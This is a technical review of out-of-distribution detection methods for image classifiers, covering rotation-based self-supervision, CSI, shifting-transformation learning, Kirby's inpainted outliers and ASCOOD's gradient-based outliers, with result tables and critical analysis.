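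Some older results for rotation naming need to be discounted. Tack and colleagues found that popular shrunken versions of two photograph collections contained noise from faulty resizing. A detector that measured only how smooth each picture was, without using a network, reached 90.5% on the shrunken ImageNet photographs but only 52.8% on properly resized ones. For networks trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10, switching to properly resized images lowered rotation naming from 90.5% to 83.2% and CSI from 97.6% to 93.3%. Golan and El-Yaniv reported 95.7% in their only test with a labelled multi-class dataset, which used the faulty images.

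### A rotated truck as a class of its own

With class labels, CSI can explicitly use what a rotated image still shows. It gives every image a joint label, such as "truck, 180 degrees", so CIFAR-10's ten classes become forty. Two different trucks at the same angle are now positives, while a truck and its rotated copy are still negatives. After training, Tack and colleagues fit a simple classifier to the features and use the maximum softmax probability as the detection score.

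| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 85.8% |
| Contrastive, with class labels | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| CSI with joint labels | 94.8% | 90.5% |
| The same, averaged over four rotations | 96.1% | 92.2% |

Labeling each image with both its class and its transformation improved accuracy and outlier detection. Training the network to reject an upside-down truck would discard the "truck" label. The joint label keeps it and also marks the image as unusual, so the network can learn about trucks from rotated images while still treating them as different from the training distribution.

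CSI's advantage over simple rotation naming shrinks once class labels are available. Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021), in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the methods on labelled CIFAR-10 with the same type of network and equal training budgets. The transformation-naming method of Hendrycks and colleagues averaged 94.1% over six OOD test sets, while CSI averaged 93.2%, or 94.4% with four rotations at test time. Class labels already train a network to separate the known objects, so the contrastive task may add less. Mohseni and colleagues' own network, which names several kinds of transformation at once, averaged 95.4%.

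### Rotated negatives in self-distillation

*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (Rafiee, Gholamipoorfard and colleagues, 2022) uses rotated images in a way that falls between CSI and rejection. It builds on DINO, which trains a vision transformer without labels. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, sort images into 4,096 groups that have no predefined meaning. The student receives large and small crops of an image, while the teacher receives only large ones, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

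Rafiee and colleagues added rotated images as negative views. For these, the student has to spread its probability equally over all 4,096 groups:

loss = −Σ p_teacher · log p_student (ordinary images) − λ · (1/4096) Σ log p_student (rotated images)

This is the uniform target of outlier exposure, applied to groups the network formed itself. Unlike CSI, the method doesn't train the network to tell one rotated image from another. But there are no human labels for the target to contradict, and the researchers report that negative views also helped the features separate CIFAR-10's own classes.

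They chose rotation because, they argue, a good negative should keep an image's low-level features and change its high-level meaning. Edges and colours appear in almost any photograph, so they are little help in judging whether an image belongs to CIFAR-10. A rotated photograph keeps most of these features, so the network has to use the arrangement of the parts, as Sinha and colleagues had argued for jigsaws.

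The experiments on CIFAR-10 partly support it. Rafiee and colleagues took negatives from either the training set or ImageNet. The averages below are computed from their individual scores and exclude STL-10, because seven of its ten classes are also in CIFAR-10.

| Negative views | AUROC on CIFAR-100 | Average of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 92.7% |
| Rotated CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 95.2% |
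| ImageNet, unrotated | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| ImageNet, rotated | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet, pixels shuffled | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Rotated copies of the network's own training images were the best negatives for the near-OOD test, as the argument implies. Shuffling pixels destroys the low-level features, and using shuffled images as negatives made detection worse than using none. But on average, rotated ImageNet photographs did better than rotated CIFAR-10 images, perhaps because they show far more kinds of object.

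When a random quarter of the ImageNet negatives stayed upright, the average over all eight test sets was 90.1%, lower than with every negative rotated (94.3%) or with none rotated (91.7%). This is hard to explain, because if rotation simply made the negatives more useful, a mixture should have fallen in between.

Rotated negatives worked much less well when CIFAR-100 was the training set and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one. Rafiee and colleagues' method reached 70.0% with rotated ImageNet images and 67.6% when they added rotated CIFAR-100 images. They list 58.9% for CSI, which also uses no labels, and 74.7% for a rotation-naming classifier trained with labels. They suggest that rotation suits CIFAR-100 less well. Mohseni and colleagues try to automate the choice of transformation.

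### What later researchers kept and changed

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) still describes CSI's results as state of the art, but objects that its rules for combining scores are heuristic. The objection is fair, because nothing in the training loss implies that similarity and length should be multiplied, or that the rotation logit should have the same weight as their product.

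Other recent work treats rotated images as normal when the objects have no fixed orientation. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) look for defects in fifteen kinds of product and material, and add rotated copies to the normal examples only for hazelnuts and screws, whose training photographs already show them at all angles. For the other thirteen, a rotated copy would not resemble any normal training image. In CSI's terms, rotation preserves the identity of a hazelnut image but is a shifting transformation for a product that always faces the same way.

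Rotation naming is also used outside OOD detection. *V-GIFT* (2026) uses it as an exercise for models that answer questions about images, which must reply with 0, 90, 180 or 270. *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) uses a rotation task to adapt such models to each new image at test time. Like Golan and El-Yaniv, both rely on knowing the correct answer without human labeling.

But a network can name the rotation correctly without using the object in the image. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) trained networks to estimate arbitrary angles and found that some had learned to infer the angle from the grid of small blocks that JPEG compression leaves in a photograph. Re-saving each training image after rotation suppressed this clue. The clue should be weaker in the four-way task, because a quarter turn maps a square grid onto itself. Still, a network that relied on any such trace would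 name rotations just as well on a jellyfish as on a truck.

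## Can the right transformations be chosen without seeing any outliers?

Rotation did best in several of the experiments described so far, mostly on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't work as well on every training set. Mohseni and colleagues compared seven transformations: rotating an image, shifting it sideways or vertically, blurring it, sharpening it, changing its colours, adding Gaussian noise and covering a rectangular part of it. Rotation was the most effective on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-30, a set of thirty ImageNet classes, but among the least effective on CIFAR-100.

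Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2022) later published a revised version of the work as *Shifting Transformation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Mohseni and colleagues' conference poster shows a similar pattern for an older method by Hendrycks and colleagues, which trains a classifier to identify geometric transformations such as rotation. Compared with an ordinary classifier, this method raised average AUROC by 5.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on ImageNet-30, but by only 0.6 on CIFAR-100. When the CIFAR-100 network was tested with CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, it lowered AUROC from 78.26% to 74.73%.

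One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 includes bowls, plates and oranges, which often have no obvious right way up. But it also includes many animals and vehicles that do, so the result would have been hard to predict from the photographs.

A rule for choosing transformations would be more useful if it relied on the training images alone. The simplest approach is to try every transformation and keep the one that gives the best detection of real OOD images, but this requires the images that pseudo-outliers are meant to replace, and the chosen transformation might work only on those images.

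### How far does a transformation move an image?

Tack and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing transformations without seeing outliers for CSI, which pushes an image's features away from those of its own transformed copies. They train plain SimCLR, without any shifting transformations, and use its familiarity score to distinguish ordinary images from transformed ones. They call the AUROC of this test the transformation's "OOD-ness". An AUROC of 50% means the score separates the two groups no better than chance. Higher values mean the transformation has shifted the images further from the originals.

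The table compares OOD-ness with the detection results from the previous section, where each transformation supplied the negatives for one-class CIFAR-10. Plain SimCLR scored 87.9%.

| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC when used as a negative |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel filter | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 89.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 76.0% | 89.2% |
| Covered rectangle | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| Shuffled patches | 83.8% | 90.7% |
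| Rotation | 85.2% | 94.3% |

The rule correctly picks out rotation and shuffling. It helps little with the other four transformations, since covering a rectangle moves images further than noise or blur does but improves detection less. With only six transformations, the rule's success with rotation and shuffling could also be partly luck.

OOD-ness can't be the only criterion, because coloured static would presumably score very high and a network would still learn little about objects from it. Tack and colleagues therefore also require the transformed images to remain semantically meaningful, so that they are near the training images but not too near. They have no measure for this second requirement, so a person has to judge it.

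The rule was more informative on textures. Tack and colleagues trained a detector on the Describable Textures Dataset, a collection of close-up surfaces and patterns, and used pictures of textiles as the OOD images. Most textures look much the same after a quarter turn, and the OOD-ness of rotation was 50.6%, almost exactly chance. Gaussian noise scored 75.7%. Detection followed the same order:

| Training | AUROC, textures against textiles |
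|---|---|
| Plain SimCLR | 70.3% |
| CSI with rotation | 65.9% |
| CSI with Gaussian noise | 80.1% |

Rotation made the detector worse than using no shifting transformation. A rotated texture is still an ordinary texture, like the gravel in the earlier example, so CSI was training the network to separate images that don't differ in any useful way. Applying the rule would have excluded rotation here without anyone looking at a textile.

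CSI also requires choosing a set of light alterations that the network should learn to ignore, and OOD-ness does not help with this choice. On one-class CIFAR-10, removing cropping from that set lowered SimCLR's AUROC from 87.9% to 55.7%, a far larger change than any shifting transformation produced. Removing conversion to grey lowered it to 78.4%, but using grey copies as negatives instead gave 88.3%. Grey copies evidently help whether the network learns to ignore the conversion or to detect it, which makes it difficult to sort transformations into those two groups.

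### Learning several transformations at once

Mohseni and colleagues avoid that division. Their method, shifting-transformation learning, trains one network on several transformations and adjusts how much each contributes.

All the tasks share an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features. The main head predicts the class of the original image. Each transformation adds a head that predicts how the image was transformed. The rotation head, for example, predicts which of four angles was used. In the full version, each transformation also adds a second head that predicts the class of the transformed image. For a truck turned by 90 degrees, the correct answers are "90 degrees" and "truck".

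With N transformations, the loss for an image x with class y is in essence

λ₀·CE(main head on x, y) + (1/N) Σ_n [ λ_n·CE(naming head n on T_n(x), setting used) + μ_n·CE(class head n on T_n(x), y) ]

T_n(x) is the image after transformation n, and the λs and μs are the task weights. If the rotation head gives the correct angle a probability of 0.90, its cross-entropy is 0.11. If the class head gives the correct class, "truck", a probability of 0.70 on the same rotated image, that adds 0.36 to the loss before weighting. A low weight reduces a task's influence on training, and a weight of zero removes the task.

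A blurred or rotated truck keeps the label "truck" throughout training, so there is no need to decide how much damage an object can take before it should lose its label. The loss uses neither the uniform target nor a "none of these" class, and no other term trains the network to treat a transformed image as unknown. "Shifting" refers here only to the change in how the image looks, and even a mild change of colour can count.

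Detection uses an ensemble score that combines the entropy of the main head's prediction with the entropies of the added heads. A higher score means the image is less familiar. Suppose the score is the sum of the entropies from the main head, a rotation head and a blur head. An image of a familiar object, such as a truck, might have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which total 0.4. An image of an unfamiliar object, such as a jellyfish, might have entropies of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, which total 2.4.

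Entropy measures only how uncertain a head's prediction is. The rotation scores in the previous section used the probability of the correct angle, so a confident but wrong prediction of a jellyfish's angle would mark it as unfamiliar. With entropy, the same prediction makes the jellyfish look familiar. The range of entropy also differs between heads. A four-way rotation head has a maximum entropy of 1.39, but a head that chooses among a hundred classes can reach 4.61, so class heads could easily dominate an unweighted sum.

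### Searching for the transformations and their weights

The seven transformations can form 127 non-empty sets, and training a network on every set would take a lot of compute. Mohseni and colleagues instead use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of the sets already tried to estimate how well the others would do, then tries a promising one. They compare sets by validation loss, measured on ID images held out from training, so the search uses no OOD images.

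Once the search has settled on a set, gradient descent adjusts the weights, again to reduce the validation loss. The weights affect that loss only indirectly, by changing how the network trains, so the method has to differentiate through the training updates themselves. For a single update, the calculation is short. Let θ be the network's parameters, η the step size, g_main the gradient of the main loss and g the gradient of one added task with weight λ. After the update, the parameters are

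θ′ = θ − η·(g_main + λ·g)

If V is the validation loss, its derivative with respect to λ is

dV(θ′)/dλ = −η·(∇V(θ′) · g)

where the last dot is the dot product of two gradients. It is positive when training on the added task moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the validation loss. For example, suppose the network has two parameters, η is 0.1 and ∇V is (3, 1). If the gradient of the rotation task is (2, 0), the dot product is 6 and the derivative is −0.6, so the weight of rotation should rise. If the gradient of the blur task is (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 and the derivative is +0.2, so the weight of blur should fall.

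In principle, gradient descent could also choose the set of transformations by pushing the weights of unhelpful ones to zero. Mohseni and colleagues report that it failed to capture how the choice of transformation affects training, so they search over sets separately. One update may not be enough to judge a task, because the task can interfere with classification at first and still improve the features later.

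The set chosen for CIFAR-100 leaves out rotation, which gave poor results there. The CIFAR-10 set is less intuitive because it includes colour changes and sharpening, which did comparatively badly on that dataset. Perhaps they work better in combination than alone, or perhaps validation loss is not precise enough to exclude them.

An ablation compared this selection with two alternatives. (The averages are best compared only with one another, since they don't match the method's main results.)

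| How the transformations were chosen | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| All of them, equally weighted | 90.36% |
| Selected on ID validation loss | 93.12% |
| Selected on real outliers | 93.24% |

Choosing transformations without outliers gained 2.76 points over weighting them equally, and access to real outliers added only 0.12 more. This is the best evidence for the method's central claim. It also shows that adding every available transformation is a poor default, although using all fifteen corruptions worked best in Techapanurak and colleagues' experiments.

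People still have to choose the pool of transformations to search, and critics argue that researchers tend to pick ones that resemble the anomalies in their tests. If the pool was chosen with the test in mind, using ID images to select from it can't remove that bias.

### Large average gains from a few test sets

On the poster, Mohseni and colleagues compare several methods, all using a ResNet-18. The table gives, for each training set, the AUROC averaged over six OOD test sets.

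| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 88.98% | 76.84% | 87.01% |
| Naming geometric transformations | 94.05% | 77.46% | 91.42% |
| CSI, averaged over four rotations | 94.37% | 79.98% | 95.67% |
| Shifting-transformation learning, naming heads only | 95.42% | 80.78% | 92.08% |
| The same with class heads added | 95.67% | 84.35% | 96.69% |

The full method improves on the ordinary classifier by 6.7 to 9.7 points without using collected outliers. On CIFAR-10 it comes close to outlier exposure, which uses real outliers and averaged 96.24%. Outlier exposure did better on SVHN digits (98.76% against 96.60%) but slightly worse on the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100 (93.41% against 94.07%).

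Class heads added almost nothing to the CIFAR-10 average but 4.6 points on ImageNet-30. Without them, the method scored well below CSI on ImageNet-30 and barely above identifying geometric transformations. Identifying more transformations therefore doesn't explain the advantage on larger photographs, which appears only when the network also learns that the transformed images keep their classes.

The lead over CSI on ImageNet-30 comes from one test set. On photographs of food, the full method scored 96.49% and CSI 89.04%. On the other five sets, CSI was slightly better on average, by 97.0% to 96.7%. (The 2022 version adds a seventh set, the scenery of Places365, but leaves the averages unchanged. Including it would make them 96.81% for the full method and 87.38% for the ordinary classifier.)

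The comparison with CSI on near-OOD images is also uncertain. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100, the poster lists CSI at 92.06% in one table and 90.6% in another, so the full method's lead is either 2.0 or 3.5 points.

The added heads help at test time as well as in training. On CIFAR-100, the main head alone averaged 79.30%, which is 2.5 points better than the ordinary classifier, while the ensemble score was 7.5 points better. So about a third of the gain remains when the other heads are used only for training, and the rest depends on using their predictions to score new images.

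Mohseni and colleagues also tested detection under fifteen image corruptions at five severities, and performance dropped. Entropy scores are likely to have this weakness because fog can make a network's predictions of both a truck's class and its orientation uncertain, and the detector treats that uncertainty as evidence of an unknown object. Training on blur and noise may reduce the problem for similar corruptions, but in bad weather a camera system could still flag many familiar trucks for human review.

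### A surprisingly high score on CIFAR-10

The full method scored 91.56% at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 ones, while the competing methods scored between 73.28% and 78.44%. This surprising result doesn't show up in the CIFAR-100 average. Several methods have made networks worse at this task.

| OOD test set | Ordinary classifier | CSI | Naming heads only | Class heads added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
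| SVHN digits | 79.18% | 87.38% | 87.11% | 90.64% |
| Textures | 75.28% | 78.31% | 85.47% | 77.99% |
| Places365 | 76.07% | 78.10% | 77.87% | 92.62% |
| ImageNet | 78.53% | 82.41% | 80.66% | 79.25% |
| LSUN | 73.73% | 75.22% | 74.32% | 74.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.26% | 78.44% | 79.25% | 91.56% |
| Average | 76.84% | 79.98% | 80.78% | 84.35% |

Adding class heads raised AUROC by 14.8 points on Places365 and 12.3 on CIFAR-10, but lowered it by 7.5 on textures. Average AUROC over the four test sets other than Places365 and CIFAR-10 fell from 81.9% to 80.5%, slightly below CSI's 80.8%. The method's clear lead on CIFAR-100 therefore depends on those two test sets.

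The Places365 score is odd because LSUN is also a collection of scenes. With naming heads only, the two sets differed by less than four points, but adding class heads widened the gap to nearly nineteen. The CIFAR-10 network shows the same pattern on a smaller scale: its AUROC rose from 93.72% to 98.73% on Places365 but fell from 95.03% to 94.12% on LSUN. If the class heads helped the network recognise that scenery contains no known object, both sets should have benefited. A difference in how the images were resized or compressed could explain why only one did, but nobody has tested this.

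That explanation is harder to apply to CIFAR-10, whose photographs have the same size and source as those in CIFAR-100. Class labels on transformed images also don't seem to be enough, because CSI's joint labels also train the network to classify a rotated truck as a truck, and CSI scored 78.44%. CSI uses only rotation, which the search rejected for CIFAR-100, so the better choice of transformations may account for some of the difference. But the version with only naming heads also used selected transformations, and it scored 79.25%.

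Adding one extra kind of head produced a gain of more than twelve points, which neither version of the work examines closely enough. The 91.56% appears unchanged in the 2022 results. For comparison, Xiong and colleagues' best method later averaged 83.34% on near-OOD images for a CIFAR-100 network. Wu and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored higher on CIFAR-10, but its baseline results were odd. Until another group reproduces the result, it is safer to judge shifting-transformation learning by its smaller gains elsewhere.

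### Why should validation loss predict outlier detection?

The selection algorithm chooses transformations that make the network better at classifying known objects, without measuring how well it detects outliers. This relies on the assumption that such a network will also be better at detecting unknown objects.

This is plausible because a network that identifies trucks by the grey road beneath them will make mistakes on held-out trucks and also accept any unfamiliar object on a road. If learning to identify rotations makes the network rely on wheels and cabs instead, both problems should improve. The gradient calculation above favours a task when training on it also helps with classification, as it would here.

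Garg and Wang make a broader version of the argument in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection through the Lens of Model Generalization*. They argue that a classifier detects outliers well if it has learned a consistent rule that generalises to new ID images, even if the rule doesn't match human labels. In a small pilot study, they trained three networks on handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as the OOD images.

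| Labels used in training | Accuracy on new digits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.72% | 84.25% |
| From clustering the images | 94.17% | 93.22% |
| Correct digits | 99.49% | 97.38% |

Networks that generalised better also detected outliers better, as predicted. But the network trained on random labels learned nothing that helped it label new digits, and it still ranked a digit above a piece of clothing 84% of the time. Much of this detection ability must come from something other than generalisation, at least when the OOD images are this different from the training images.

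Garg and Wang's main method learns features without human labels, groups the training images into clusters and trains a classifier to predict each image's cluster. At test time, it measures the activations in one block of the network, which tend to be stronger for familiar images. They choose the settings by ID generalisation, much as Mohseni and colleagues choose transformations.

For the first stage, they compared four ways of learning features, judging each by how well an image's nearest neighbours predicted its class. The method with the best neighbour accuracy also gave the best detector on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy ranged from 57% to 62% and AUROC from 79.38% to 86.21%. The relationship was weaker on ImageNet. A network with 80% neighbour accuracy gave an AUROC of 90.35%, and two networks with 75% gave 89.85% and 90.06%.

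The number of clusters is a harder test. Garg and Wang recommend looking at the gap between training and test accuracy, where a small gap suggests good generalisation. These are the results for CIFAR-100:

| Clusters | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.7% | 5.3 | 74.50% |
| 20 | 87.1% | 5.6 | 76.28% |
| 50 | 85.4% | 5.1 | 79.26% |
| 100 | 84.6% | 4.3 | 85.71% |
| 200 | 79.0% | 4.5 | 86.21% |
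| 500 | 53.2% | 5.5 | 78.59% |

Choosing the number of clusters with the smallest gap gives 100, which has an AUROC only half a point below the best choice. On CIFAR-10, the same rule gives 20, which was the best choice. Choosing by test accuracy would have selected the worst detector on CIFAR-100, because predicting one of ten broad groups is easier than predicting one of two hundred. Garg and Wang acknowledge that the gap can't identify the best number exactly and that they have no formal theory for the link.

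Choosing transformations by validation loss is easier for Mohseni and colleagues because their main task stays the same whichever transformations they add. A lower loss always means better performance on the same classes.

Even then, a more accurate network can be a worse detector. Xiong and colleagues compared two training recipes for a ResNet-50, and choosing between them by accuracy would have selected the network that could barely detect outliers with its energy score. Validation loss might have partly revealed the problem, because it also rises when the network is less confident in its correct answers. A correct prediction has a loss of 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.36 at 0.70, but both count equally towards accuracy.

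Validation loss also measures only how well the network separates the known classes. A classifier of cats and trucks can do this almost perfectly by detecting fur, but it will then accept a fox as a cat. A transformation task that taught it the shape of a cat's muzzle would help it reject the fox but would hardly change its validation loss, so the search would be unlikely to choose that task. If the training set already included foxes and wolves, the network would need muzzle shape to tell the animals apart, and the same task would lower validation loss. Selection by validation loss should therefore work best when the known classes differ from one another in the same ways that unknown objects differ from them. Repeating the comparison with real-outlier selection on training sets with very different classes would test this directly.

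## Can only the part of the image that defines its class be destroyed?

A network that labels waterbirds correctly may be relying on the water. Most of the transformations described so far do little to correct this because they change the whole picture. For example, a jigsaw of a duck on a lake breaks up both the duck and the lake, so the network can learn to reject the jigsaw by its seams and still classify an empty lake as a waterbird with high confidence.

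A photograph of an empty lake is a spurious OOD image if its background is familiar from training but it contains no known class. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a CIFAR-10 classifier classified photographs of the sea as ships with an average confidence of about 0.6, and photographs of mountains as airplanes with about 0.4, where 0.1 would be ideal.

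One remedy is to remove the bird from a training image, keep the lake, and train the network to reject the result. This outlier has the same background and overall look as the original, so the missing bird should be the only clue. The method must first locate the bird, then fill the hole without leaving traces that the network could use instead.

### Painting the background over the object

Kim and colleagues' method, Kirby, finds the object with a class activation map, which rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of an image contributes to a class. Kirby erases every pixel rated 0.3 or higher and fills the hole by spreading colours inwards from its edge, a technique called inpainting. A small extra network then learns to use the classifier's features to tell the original images from the inpainted ones. The classifier doesn't change, so it loses no accuracy on the images it labels.

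Inpainting leaves smears, which the extra network could learn to detect. Kirby therefore replaces about half of the inpainted images with an unpainted crop a quarter of the size, taken as far from the hole as possible. The table shows how AUROC changed as Kim and colleagues added these steps. The photographs in STL-10 are larger, at 96 pixels square.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
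| Random region erased | 95.16% | 88.10% | 83.35% |
| Class region erased | 95.30% | 88.81% | 84.28% |
| Class region erased and filled in | 96.33% | 90.07% | 87.76% |
| The same, with crops | 97.03% | 92.31% | 89.50% |

Using the map to find the object, instead of removing a random region, added less than a point on every dataset. Most of the gain came from filling the hole and adding crops. But this comparison may underrate the map because it was made before inpainting. An unfilled hole is easy to detect wherever it is, so the network doesn't need to learn what is missing. It would be fairer to compare the map with a random region that was also inpainted, but the table doesn't include that result.

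Another comparison suggests that the choice of region does matter once the hole is filled. Maps from an early layer of the classifier respond mainly to edges and textures, while maps from the last layer respond to larger parts of objects. Using maps from the last block instead of the first lowered average FPR95 from 38.20% to 30.83%. But more accurate maps didn't help further, as three kinds of map gave average AUROCs within 0.1 points of one another despite differing by almost four points in how well they located objects.

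Crops can also serve as outliers without any inpainting. In *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2024) take many random crops of the training images and compare them with the class descriptions using a vision-language model, which measures how well an image matches a written description. The crops that match worst become the outliers. A typical one would be a crop of water beside a duck. It has no smears or seams, and making it doesn't require a map from the network being tested. But the vision-language model may also associate ducks with water, in which case it would rate the crop as a good match for "duck" and a needed outlier would be left out.

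### Changing the pixels that matter most to the network

Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, proposes ASCOOD, which alters the object instead of painting over it. ASCOOD locates the object with the gradient of the network it is training, so it needs no separate map or inpainting. Regmi names Kirby and BackMix, another method that uses backgrounds, as closely related methods.

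Let z_c be the logit of the image's true class. Its gradient with respect to the image x is

G = ∂z_c/∂x

G contains one number for each colour value of each pixel, and that number gives the rate at which the logit rises as the value increases. ASCOOD assumes that the largest numbers, positive or negative, mark the object. It therefore keeps a fixed share of them, usually a tenth, and sets the rest to zero. If G_inv is the result, the outlier is

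x′ = x + α·G_inv

where α sets the size of the change. Suppose an image has only four values, 0.20, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, with gradients 2, −1, 0.1 and 0. Keeping the larger half leaves 2 and −1. With α = 0.1, the image becomes 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40, and the logit rises by about 2 × 0.20 + (−1) × (−0.10) = 0.50. Subtracting the same amounts would lower it by about 0.50.

The alternative is to shuffle the selected pixels among themselves without changing their values. A tenth of a 32×32 image is about 102 pixels. Shuffling moves whole pixels, so each pixel needs a single score instead of one for each colour. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, adds up exp(G) over the three colours and selects the pixels with the highest totals.

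This rule favours shuffling pixels that would raise the logit if they were brighter over those that would lower it, so it doesn't quite select the pixels that matter most. A pixel with gradients of 1, 0 and 0 scores 4.72, and one with no gradient scores 3. A pixel with gradients of −5, 0 and 0 scores only 2.01, although the logit is far more sensitive to it.

Whichever method produces the outlier, ASCOOD gives it the uniform target of outlier exposure.

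### Why add the gradient instead of subtracting it?

Adding and subtracting change the same pixels by the same amount, so they should do similar damage to the object. But subtraction lowers the logit of the true class, so the network's confidence on the resulting image is often already low, and training on it has little effect. Addition raises that logit, which should produce an image that the network would accept with high confidence.

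The strength of the training signal shows why this matters. With the uniform target, the loss pushes down the logit of class k in proportion to p′_k − 1/K, where p′_k is the probability that the network gives the class on the outlier. With ten classes, an outlier that still gets 0.90 for "duck" produces a push of 0.80. One that gets 0.15 produces a push of 0.05. (Regmi gives this formula, but it doesn't match the loss he writes down, which has the two distributions the other way round. That loss would push a 0.99 outlier by only 0.07 instead of 0.89, so the explanation depends on which version the code uses.)

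The argument also needs a step size α small enough to guarantee that the logit rises but large enough to destroy the object. Regmi lowers α from 300 to 30 during training on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs described below, but uses 0.1 on photographs of aircraft and cars. Gradients vary in size between networks, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but a step of 0.1 may leave an aircraft almost intact. The outlier would then be much like an adversarial example in reverse, an ordinary-looking image with small changes that make the network more confident in the right answer.

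Regmi tested the three kinds of outlier on fine-grained OOD images. For Aircraft, the network learned 90 aircraft models and had to reject 10 others. For Car, it learned 150 car models and had to reject 46 others. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC.

| Outliers | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels | 47.98% / 83.87% | 63.84% / 85.38% |
| Gradient subtracted | 50.15% / 83.64% | 60.20% / 86.27% |
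| Gradient added | 47.94% / 89.75% | 40.76% / 91.86% |

Adding was much better on Car. On Aircraft, it raised AUROC by about six points but hardly changed FPR95, which varied by about five points between runs. The aircraft that most resembled known models were evidently as hard to reject as before.

Shuffling did worse on Car than using no outliers, where an ordinary classifier scored by its maximum softmax probability had 58.17% and 87.12%. Shuffling did well on Car when the OOD images were unrelated photographs, with an FPR95 of 2.09% against 4.28% for adding. Training on shuffled pixels can apparently help a network reject pictures with no car in them without helping it reject a new model of car.

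Adding and subtracting alter the same pixels equally, so destroying the object can't explain the 19-point difference in FPR95 on Car, and the direction of the change must matter. The mask makes little difference. In his earlier version, Regmi reports 48.45% and 89.14% on Aircraft and 43.00% and 91.32% on Car when using the whole gradient instead of the largest tenth, nearly the same as with the mask. He points out that the gradient is larger on the object, so most of the change should fall there even without a mask.

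### Features of a fixed length

ASCOOD also changes the network itself. Before the last layer computes the logits, it standardises each image's list of features h:

h̃ = σ · (h − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h)

With σ = 0.5, the feature values 1, 2 and 3 become −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and so do 10, 20 and 30. The network can therefore no longer raise its confidence just by scaling up its features. For m features, the length of h̃ is always σ·√(m − 1), or about 11.3 for the 512 features of a ResNet-18.

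Regmi uses standardisation to balance the two parts of the loss. When the network gives the correct class of a training image a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the classification loss on that class's logit has a magnitude of only 0.01. For an outlier that the network assigns to a class with probability 0.90, the magnitude is 0.80, so the outliers could dominate training. If standardisation holds the confidence on the training image down to 0.85, the magnitude for that image rises to 0.15.

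The comparison has to use the same detection score throughout to separate this effect from that of the outliers. ASCOOD uses the NNGuide score on Aircraft and the Relation score on Car. Both also work with an ordinary classifier.

| Training | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.23% / 85.13% | 56.25% / 86.77% |
| Gradient added, features unchanged | 55.21% / 88.73% | 54.89% / 90.21% |
| Gradient added, features scaled to length 1 | 54.30% / 85.70% | 51.86% / 89.70% |
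| Gradient added, features standardised | 47.94% / 89.75% | 40.76% / 91.86% |

The outliers alone raised AUROC by about three and a half points on both datasets but did little to lower FPR95, which rose on Aircraft. Standardisation then lowered FPR95 by 7 points on Aircraft and 14 on Car, while adding only one or two points of AUROC. Standardisation isn't enough by itself, because the networks trained with shuffled pixels also had standardised features and still did badly on Car. The table has no row for a standardised network trained without outliers, which would complete the comparison.

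Regmi compared the two ways of fixing the length on CIFAR-100, using shuffled pixels. Scaling to length 1 (L2 normalisation) gave an FPR95 of 40.81% and an AUROC of 85.26%, while standardising gave 29.90% and 91.35%. An ordinary classifier with SCALE, the score ASCOOD uses there, had 53.20% and 81.97%. If all three used SCALE, choosing standardisation over L2 normalisation accounted for about half of the improvement in FPR95 over the ordinary classifier and about two thirds of the improvement in AUROC.

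The better result may be due to the length of the features rather than how it is fixed. Standardised features were about eleven times as long as the scaled ones, and length makes a large difference. On Waterbirds, FPR95 was 11.37% with σ at 0.5, 34.01% at 0.1 and 51.75% at 2.5. Scaling the features to length 11 instead of 1 would be a better test of standardisation.

### One method, four kinds of outlier

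Regmi reports large gains on seven training sets, but the earlier version of the paper shows that the outliers differ from one training set to another. The main scores are the same in both versions, so the conference results presumably use the same outliers as the earlier version. The first column of scores is for an ordinary classifier using the maximum softmax probability.

| Training set | Outliers | Ordinary | ASCOOD |
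|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Gradient added | 63.79% / 80.53% | 47.94% / 89.75% |
| Car | Gradient added | 58.17% / 87.12% | 40.76% / 91.86% |
| Waterbirds | Gradient added | 60.41% / 77.18% | 11.37% / 97.48% |
| ImageNet-100 | Gradient added | 41.24% / 88.80% | 23.12% / 94.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | High-gradient pixels shuffled | 57.49% / 78.48% | 29.90% / 91.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels shuffled | 29.94% / 91.06% | 7.69% / 98.32% |
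| CelebA | Gaussian noise added | 56.00% / 82.53% | 42.62% / 86.50% |

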